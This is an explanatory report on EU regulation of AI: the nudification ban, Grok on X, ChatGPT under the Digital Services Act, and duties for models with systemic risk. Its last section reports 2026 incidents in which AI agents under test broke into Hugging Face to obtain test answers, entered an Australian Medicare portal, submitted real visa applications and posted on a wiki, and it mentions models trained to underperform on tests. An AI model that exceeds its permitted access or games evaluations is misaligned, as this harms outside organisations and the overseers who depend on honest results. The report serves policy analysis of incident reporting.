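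A website that advertises itself as a way to undress people clearly falls under the AI Act's ban, because that is its intended purpose. General image generators like Grok fall under a second test, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in full in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A provider breaks the ban if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its system, users can get them without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

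An image generator might block a request to undress someone but produce the image whenever the user rewords the request. Its provider would probably break the ban if the provider knew of this workaround and did nothing. A provider that used the best available filters and fixed reported workarounds could comply even if an occasional image got through. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

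For images of adults, the ban covers only those that show intimate parts, such as genitals, exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts, or sexually explicit activity. Many of the images on X in January showed women in bikinis or underwear, so the ban would probably not have covered them. The Digital Services Act has no such limit and requires X to assess harm to wellbeing and the risk of gender-based violence even when an individual picture is lawful.

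This supports Vergnolle's view that Europe may have needed to enforce its existing rules more than it needed new ones. McNamara, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the amendment, saw "a big lack of legal certainty" before the ban. According to Euronews (2026), no EU law specifically prohibited nudification, though several rules on content, privacy and transparency applied.

Vergnolle's argument works well for X, which already had a duty to assess and reduce the risk, but it is weaker for a small nudification site, which has no duty to assess systemic risks. The ban applies to providers of any size. It also covers Grok's separate app and website without anyone having to show that they are related systems of X.

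Fines for breaking the new rule can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, and people can complain to an authority or go directly to court. National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. In June 2026, a national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully defined how the national authorities and the AI Office would divide the work (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*).

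The day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but small sites may be hard to pursue one by one.

The Commission is therefore also using the Digital Services Act to target the services through which people find these tools. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says the Commission has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they assess the risk and keep the apps from spreading. If an app store removes an app, its developer loses many potential users even if national authorities never reach the developer.

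### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

X was a social network that added a chatbot, Grok, while ChatGPT started as a chatbot and later added a search engine. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot subject to the Digital Services Act's strictest duties (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

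The act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT does this when it looks up current information before answering. OpenAI reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of this function in the EU over the six months to March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold. The figure excludes people who used ChatGPT only without web search, because that use does not fit the definition.

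OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will then have the same duties as the largest platforms, including keeping a public archive of advertisements. OpenAI announced weeks before the designation that it would let advertisers place ads in ChatGPT across Europe.

It is less clear how far these duties cover ordinary conversations. Suppose ChatGPT gives two people the same outdated instructions for voting by post. It found the first person's answer by searching the web, and generated the second person's from what the model learned in training. Only the first person was using a search engine, although both may miss the deadline as a result.

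Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it with the Commission's designation of Snapchat, which covers its social network but not its private messaging. They see a case for treating ordinary chat as a "related system" of the search engine, as Vergnolle does with Grok and X. Even if that argument fails, they think OpenAI will have to examine how it designs and trains the model, because design and training affect which sources ChatGPT selects and how it presents them.

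The second argument seems sound for answers that use the web, since the same model writes them. But under it, OpenAI would not necessarily have to assess a long private conversation about self-harm in which ChatGPT never searches the web. For a vulnerable user, that conversation may be riskier than anything the search function produces.

Harm will also be harder to measure on ChatGPT than it was on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate could sample Grok's images because Grok posted them publicly, whereas each ChatGPT answer goes only to the person who asked. Researchers can ask ChatGPT their own questions, but they will need data from OpenAI to learn how often real users receive harmful answers. Vetted researchers will be able to request such data, though OpenAI may dispute whether that right covers conversations that don't involve a search.

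### How the two EU laws divide these services

Services like these can come under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, which has its own duties for developers of the most capable models. Recital 118, in the AI Act's explanatory introduction, is meant to keep companies from having to do the same work twice. If a model is inside a designated platform or search engine, authorities should presume that its provider has met the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

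A weakness of the presumption is that it relies on the platform's risk assessment to deal with the model, and X's reports never mentioned Grok. The exception for risks outside the Digital Services Act may not apply, because the Act covers sexual deepfakes. Read literally, the presumption could benefit a company because it has a duty to assess the risk, even if it neglected that duty.

The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment would have reinforced this approach. Hacker and colleagues read it as leaving advance checks of such combined services entirely to the Commission's Digital Services Act team. The adopted amendment also extends the AI Office's authority to AI systems that are built into a very large platform or search engine, or that constitute one, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Grok on X fits the first description, and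 ChatGPT's search function arguably fits the second.

The AI Office's new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The Commission can now act under both laws. Under the nudification ban, the AI Office can examine whether Grok has adequate safeguards. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission examines whether X assessed and reduced the risk of using Grok on its platform. This division of work could still miss risks that come from combining Grok with X.

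### Would a joint assessment have helped?

Hacker and colleagues propose a "reciprocal risk analysis", in which the platform would assess how the AI changes its existing risks, and the AI provider would assess how the model behaves under the platform's conditions. Both would also look for new risks that arise only from combining the two.

The first part would have required X to consider how Grok's image editor changed the risk of sexual abuse on its service. The editor let users make a deepfake of a stranger with one short message, when previously they had needed another tool and some effort.

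The second part would have put xAI's safety tests in context. If Grok refused 99 percent of requests to undress someone, a test with 1,000 requests would produce ten images, which a developer might accept. If users of X made 500,000 such requests a day, Grok would produce 5,000 images a day and post all of them publicly.

The third part would have covered effects that neither X nor xAI would find by examining only its own product. On X, the woman in a picture and people who know her could see it as soon as Grok posted it. Other users could see how easy it was to make such a picture and copy the request. The attention also brought X more traffic, which weakened its incentive to stop.

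A joint assessment would have made it much harder for X to leave Grok out, but it would not have made X candid about the risks. X had already rated child sexual abuse material as a low risk and could have been just as optimistic about Grok. The Digital Services Act requires a company to send its assessment to the Commission before launch but not to wait for approval, so X could still have released the function on 29 December.

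Releasing the function to a small group first might have prevented more harm. The staged rollouts that CrowdStrike adopted after its outage could also work for a new AI function. If X had tested the image editor on 1 percent of its users and checked what they asked for, it would probably have found the problem within days. A joint assessment could require such a trial and set a level of misuse at which the company must stop the rollout.

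The proposal would be harder to apply when a platform uses another company's model. The platform would need the developer's test results, and the developer would need to know how people use the model on the platform. Either company might withhold this information to protect trade secrets. Hacker and colleagues also cite critics who fear that overlapping laws will produce duplicate or conflicting assessments. A joint document could reduce that problem, but only if authorities accept it under both laws.

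OpenAI avoids the first difficulty because it both develops ChatGPT's models and runs its search function. It could assess answers with and without a web search together, wherever the law's exact boundary lies. The public may not learn soon whether it has done so. If OpenAI's first assessment takes as long to be published as those of the first designated platforms, it will come out in spring 2028.

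## The EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk

The Digital Services Act applies to ChatGPT through its search function, while the AI Act regulates the model that writes ChatGPT's answers, whichever product it is in. The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. All developers of such models have some basic duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also look for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. These extra duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

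### The legal definition

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

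Hacker and colleagues find three elements in this wording. The harm must be significant. It must be able to spread from the model to products that other companies build on it, and so to their users. It must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

The requirement that a risk be specific to such capabilities is the hardest to interpret. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broad reading, but they conclude that the law supports a narrower one, in which a risk is specific if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Under the broad reading, it would be enough that the most advanced models have the capability in question. Even writing text would then count, and the Act would cover discrimination and false statements by a wide range of models. The strictest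 reading would require the whole category of risk to be new, and almost nothing would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.

Suppose older models would cause an expected €10 million of damage a year by helping hackers, and the newest would cause €100 million. That risk would be systemic in the Act's sense. If biased answers caused €500 million of damage a year whether the model was old or new, that risk would not be systemic, despite the greater damage, because the newest models would add nothing to it.

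Hacker and colleagues consider this a mistake, because less advanced models, such as older deepfake tools, can also do widespread harm. They accept that legislators may have good reasons to place duties on only a few models, such as sparing small companies, drawing a clear line or concentrating enforcement where the danger is greatest. They object to writing that choice into the definition of risk, because a model can then drop out of the class when a better one appears, even though it is as dangerous and as widely used as before. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, Facebook remains a very large platform when someone launches a more sophisticated one.

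The objection is weaker for help with weapons, where new capabilities are the main concern, than for discrimination, where the harm depends more on how many people use the model.

The reference to the EU market is also awkward because damage to public debate or the environment may never show up clearly in prices or sales. The wording may come from the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise its internal market. But the EU adopted the Digital Services Act under the same power without limiting systemic risk to effects on the market. Hacker and colleagues suggest reading "market" broadly, as a legal order that includes fundamental rights. The definition gives this reading some support, since it lists harm to fundamental rights among the ways a risk can affect the market. If judges agree, the phrase will exclude very little. The Commission can publish its own interpretation, but only the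 EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative one.

### How a model enters the class

The Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Capability is hard to measure directly, so under Article 51 a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

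Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. This can happen before training ends, because developers have to plan large training runs and set aside the computing power in advance (Recital 112).

The provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. Hacker and colleagues would also exempt a highly capable model that posed no systemic risk for another reason, such as near-perfect safeguards. The capability test is more cautious because safeguards can fail or be removed.

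The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific advisers, even if the model is below the compute threshold. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on capability tests, including how independently the model can act and which tools it can use;
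- the model's reach among businesses, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only for new reasons. The Commission must ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

### Estimating training compute

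A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model from its size and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. Predicting one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

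For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is 20 percent above the threshold. The model would cross the threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens, but a developer that had planned the full run from the start would have to notify the Commission much earlier.

The Commission's examples fit the formula. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, for which the Commission gives 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. A developer can also estimate compute from hardware use. In another example, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or about 490 trillion operations a second per chip. At that speed, the 200-billion-parameter model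 would need about 6.8 million chip-hours. If a chip costs €2 an hour to rent, the final training run would cost about €14 million, an amount many companies could afford, though this doesn't count staff or failed experiments.

The formula overestimates compute for some designs if it counts every parameter. Many large models are partly made up of separate sections, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. If the example model used 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters at a time, the estimate would fall to 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, well under the threshold. The formula also leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The legal threshold applies to cumulative compute, so the developer has to add these stages.

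Even an exact count of training operations does not measure what a model can do. If better methods halved the computation needed to train an equally capable model, from 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the presumption would not apply to the new model. Models can also solve harder problems when they use more computation on each answer, and training compute does not include that computation.

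The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe compute as "an imperfect proxy" for capability, but the Commission still prefers it for now because it combines the size of the model and of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The guidelines use a lower figure, 10<sup>23</sup>, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, but a model that can only forecast the weather does not qualify, however much compute was used to train it.

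A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's guideline is that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 200-billion-parameter model, that would be 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A modification that uses far less compute, such as training the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, could therefore make the model riskier without making the company a provider under this guideline.

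### A fixed number and a moving frontier

The legal definition refers to the most advanced models at any given time, but the threshold stays at 10<sup>25</sup> until the Commission changes it. As computing gets cheaper, more models will pass the threshold without being among the most advanced.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties. In July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of its section on systemic risk raised this problem in a statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of that section, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the section for about 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, find measures other than compute, or give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

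The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The version in force on 27 July 2026 still had the original figure. One possible replacement comes from *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which proposes combining the results of many existing capability tests into a simple overall measure to identify the most advanced models. This would bring the threshold closer to the legal definition, though developers could train their models to do well, or deliberately badly, on the chosen tests.

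A better measure of capability would still not measure how much society depends on a model. Hacker and colleagues point out that a small model deeply embedded in critical infrastructure could fall outside the Act's duties, while a very large one with few users could be subject to them. The Commission can answer that Annex XIII lets it consider reach. Recital 111 also treats significant market impact due to reach as a separate reason to classify a model as posing systemic risk.

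But the number of users is a crude measure of dependence. A model that runs payments for 20 large banks could matter more than one that writes advertisements for 10,000 shops. Annex XIII doesn't mention how hard a model would be to replace, which is one of the four criteria that EU financial authorities use for critical technology suppliers. Designation also doesn't change the definition of systemic risk, so a provider that the Commission designated for its reach could argue that an ordinary outage, or a bias that many older models share, is not specific to the most advanced capabilities.

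Hiring software like pymetrics would usually fall outside these rules, because a model that only scores job applicants is not general-purpose. Recruitment instead comes under the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, which the 2026 amendment postponed to December 2027.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties. They must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm;
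- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, releasing or using the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattack.

The duty to assess risks covers development as well as release, so a provider must also assess dangers that arise while only its own staff are using the model. The duty to protect the model matters because anyone who steals its parameters can run a copy without the provider's safeguards.

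Article 55 does not require the provider to publish its assessment, and the authorities must keep what they receive confidential. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires the largest platforms to publish theirs. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a weapon would itself be dangerous. But if X had not had to publish its risk reports, reviewers could not have found that the reports left out Grok. Outsiders may never be able to check the assessment of an AI model in this way.

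The Act does not explain how to carry out these duties. A provider can rely on the Code of Practice to show that it complies until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A provider that follows neither the Code nor such a standard must show the Commission another adequate method of complying.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter first writes a framework describing how it will assess risks, which levels of risk it will accept and who is responsible. It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The company must carry out a full risk assessment before release, at a minimum. It also runs smaller tests throughout the model's life, for example each time training reaches a certain amount of compute.

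**Identifying risks.** The provider draws up a list of systemic risks that the model could pose. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples such as major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. The American research centre CSET notes that the provider must always include four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
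- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model;
- cyber offence, or help with attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation, such as using a model to mislead people on a large scale.

The provider analyses each risk by estimating how likely and how severe the harm is. For cyber offence, it might give the model a test network to break into and compare the result with what attackers can do without the model. The provider must account for the software others are likely to build around the model and the computing power available when people use it, since both can make the model more dangerous than it looks in a simple test.

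To decide which risks are acceptable, the provider must set levels of risk in advance, justify them, and describe the safeguards that each level requires. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest level that its existing models have reached. For example, a model might reach a certain level when it can find serious flaws in widely used software without expert help. If the provider expects this to happen in six months, it can plan to have the safeguards ready by then.

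If the risk is too high, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the assessment from the beginning. It might train the model to refuse certain requests, restrict who can use it, or protect its parameters more closely. Repeating the full assessment makes sense because a safeguard can fail, or may reduce one risk without affecting the others.

The provider sends the AI Office a report on the model before release, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The provider does not have to wait for the office's approval.

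The weakest point is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. Bank regulators set minimum capital requirements, but no regulator has set a maximum for how much a model may help a hacker. A company that is behind its competitors has a reason to set loose limits. The Code makes this harder to hide because the company must justify its limits and record how and why it changes its framework. The AI Office can then compare companies, which the European Board for Digital Services has struggled to do with platforms that all use different scales.

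### The missing fundamental-rights risks

Three of the Code's four specified risks concern weapons, hacking and loss of control. The fourth, harmful manipulation, has only a limited bearing on fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues trace the list to a dispute during the drafting. Some participants wanted to focus on extreme dangers to society, while others wanted equal attention for harms such as discrimination, which already affect many people but have costs that companies find harder to calculate.

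The outcome was a compromise. A provider must consider fundamental rights as one of the general types of risk when it draws up its list, but discrimination and false statements are not among the four risks it must always assess. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers or the AI Office will give much attention to risks outside those four.

A defender of the Code could reply that discrimination depends heavily on how people use a model, so the employer or the maker of the hiring tool is better placed to test for it. This argument holds for a single employer's decisions, but it is weaker for an error that repeats across hundreds of products built on one model, because the model's provider could test for that error before release. The law already allows the AI Office to ask whether a provider considered such a test, without a change to the Code.

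### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission (2025) keeps a public list of the companies that have signed the general-purpose AI code of practice. By August 2025 it included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also warned that the Code would hold back advanced AI in Europe and the European companies that want to build on it.

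Kaplan's objection has some basis in the wording of the Act. Article 55 requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but doesn't mention the Code's requirements to set levels of acceptable risk and forecast when models will exceed them. Still, a duty to assess a risk means little unless someone decides how much risk is acceptable. Meta also remains bound by the Act. By refusing the Code, it avoided the Code's method but gave up a ready-made way to show compliance, so it may face more legal uncertainty than the companies that signed.

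Whether the burden is excessive depends on who would otherwise bear it. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) argues that duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. A developer chooses the training data and the built-in safeguards, and can foresee some dangers that arise in every use of the model. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs the developer €5 million. If 10,000 business customers each spent €10,000 on their own tests instead, they would pay €100 million in total and still could not examine the model's parameters or change its training.

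The complaint is more convincing when applied to smaller developers. The Code allows small and medium-sized companies simpler ways to comply, but it was designed for a handful of very large ones. If the threshold stays the same and a €14 million training run is enough to cross it, companies with far fewer staff than Google will have the same legal duties.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission alone enforces these duties, through the AI Office. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice". It held these discussions throughout the first year, when it could not yet compel providers to take part. Most of the relevant providers had signed the Code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use formal powers if discussions fail.

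| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information | To check whether a provider complies, or at the request of its scientific advisers |
| Evaluate a model | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |
| Request safeguards | If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where necessary and appropriate |
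| Order interim measures | If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach |
| Impose a fine | If a provider breaks the rules intentionally or negligently |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for access to a model's source code, parameters and hosting infrastructure, and to inspect and change the system's state while testing it. The Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests, because the provider could otherwise study the Commission's questions and train its model to answer them well.

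The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the most experienced testers, because AI developers often hire them.

The Commission can use interim measures to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. In an ordinary case, the provider receives preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to respond. The Commission can fine a provider up to five years after the conduct ended, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

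The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15 percent of turnover, for one with a turnover of €100 million. The 3 percent rate is half the maximum under the Digital Services Act. The Commission can also fine a provider for failing to carry out a measure it has requested.

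Article 93 lets the Commission request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and similar duties, but it does not mention Article 55. If a provider wrote a careless risk assessment for a model that raised no obvious concern in testing, the Commission could fine the provider, but it is unclear whether it could use Article 93 to require a better assessment. Temu, by contrast, had to produce a new risk analysis under the Digital Services Act.

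Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 also have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. The experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models the rules were meant for. All three came out before August 2025, so the duties may not apply to them until most users have moved on to newer models.

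A company that builds products on a model can complain to the Commission if it thinks the model's provider has broken the rules. The Commission opened a channel for these complaints in July 2026, described in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The channel is for these companies only, so a person harmed by one of their products cannot use it.

### The AI Office and the Scientific Panel

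How well these powers work depends on the staff who use them. The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament before the enforcement powers took effect. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce but has attracted leading specialists by hiring quickly and paying well above normal government salaries.

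The safety unit's 40 people might be enough for a small class of models. If providers released 30 covered models a year, the unit could spend 16 months of one person's time on each, provided it did nothing else. With 300 models, that would fall to about seven weeks. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or concentrates on the most dangerous models, it will have to hire many more people just to read the reports properly.

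On 1 June 2026 the European Commission announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most work at universities, and they serve for two years in a personal capacity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. It advises on which models to classify as having systemic risk and how to test them. It can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, and it can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk. Such an alert is one of the grounds for designating a model or starting an evaluation.

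The panel lets people outside the companies and the Commission raise concerns that neither has acted on. But its members are bound by confidentiality, so the public may not learn what they advise. The new rules had their first serious test on 9 October 2026, when the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models.

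## AI models that entered outside systems in 2026, and who had to be told

Several of the incidents behind the Scientific Panel's special meeting on 9 October began as tests of how well AI models can hack. During 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the open internet and entered other organisations' computer systems, though nobody had told them to and those organisations had not agreed to take part in any test. In her speech to the panel, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

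### Who knew, and when

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its agents were responsible, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, and a powerful unreleased model.

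OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's own technical report. In late May, an internal team noticed that models under test were reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

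Anthropic searched its own records because of OpenAI's announcement, according to the essay *The Courtesy Regime* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An unsigned news report, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026), dates the start of the search to 23 July and the earliest incident to April. If those dates are right, Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest incident.

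In June, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that OpenAI told the Australian government in September, a month after discovering the entry, by emailing a general public inbox. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

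Two other cases involved websites that anyone could use. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. In the other case, OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 times on a dormant German-language wiki over two months, and some of the posts were messages between agents.

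| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers found it | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | Earliest reportedly in April | Anthropic searched its records | 30 July |
| Anthropic model on a US visa site | May and August | Anthropic told the government | October |
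| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | June | OpenAI told the government in September | September |
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | By mid-July | Hugging Face detected it | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |

### Was it a serious incident?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report a "serious incident". Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the following:

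- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Hugging Face break-in did not clearly lead to any of these. Nobody was hurt, and the platform kept running. Fischer and Presta conclude that the definition arguably excludes the attack. They also note most of the reported incidents exposed no personal data. If the stolen files had included customers' records, the break-in might have counted as a breach of fundamental-rights duties, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

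Arguing that the intrusion harmed property is possible but difficult. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, written for high-risk AI systems, lists as factors how significant the damaged property is and whether the damage is permanent. Copying a company's code leaves the original in place. Hugging Face had to spend money investigating and securing its servers, but it could repair them.

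The word "indirectly" in the definition might help the event qualify, because many companies build products on files they download from Hugging Face. An intruder with access to those files could alter one and reach every company that uses it, so a single failed test might become a systemic risk in the ordinary sense. But the event counts under the definition only if serious harm follows.

The definition therefore depends on an incident's effects, although its causes may matter more. Suppose one agent deletes a small firm's only copy of its accounts by mistake, while another gets past several safeguards and takes only the answers to a test. The first is more likely to count as a serious incident in law, but the second may be the better warning of what future models could do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the United Nations, was concerned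 about the second kind. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it found that stopping the OpenAI agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It added that a local failure could spread across national borders, so AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security.

The Commission has tried to widen the category of serious incidents to include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that its guidance is not binding. The Code of Practice also covers such breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, so they would find it awkward to argue that a break-in by their own agents did not concern the AI Office.

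### How soon, and to whom

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's AI Act requires these reports "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days.

The Code of Practice allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

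For the Hugging Face break-in, the deadline depends on when the five days began. If OpenAI first learned of its agents' role on 16 July, they ended on 21 July, the day of its public statement. If they began with the alert of 27 June, they ended on 2 July. The later deadline is easier to defend, because an alert about agents moving around inside OpenAI's network is not yet evidence of a break-in at another company. In either case, OpenAI met the deadline only if it told the AI Office in time, and a public statement does not replace that notice.

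Neither deadline clearly applies to the wiki, because OpenAI's agents stole nothing and nobody has shown any measurable harm. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission anyway. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed this but would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether there was undue delay. Reuters had established that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything. Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

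These deadlines would not have helped Australia, because Article 55 requires providers to report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to the national authorities responsible for the Act. It doesn't require them to tell governments outside the EU or the organisation whose system the model entered. A provider could meet its duty by reporting to the AI Office on the fifth day, even if the system's owner still didn't know about the entry.

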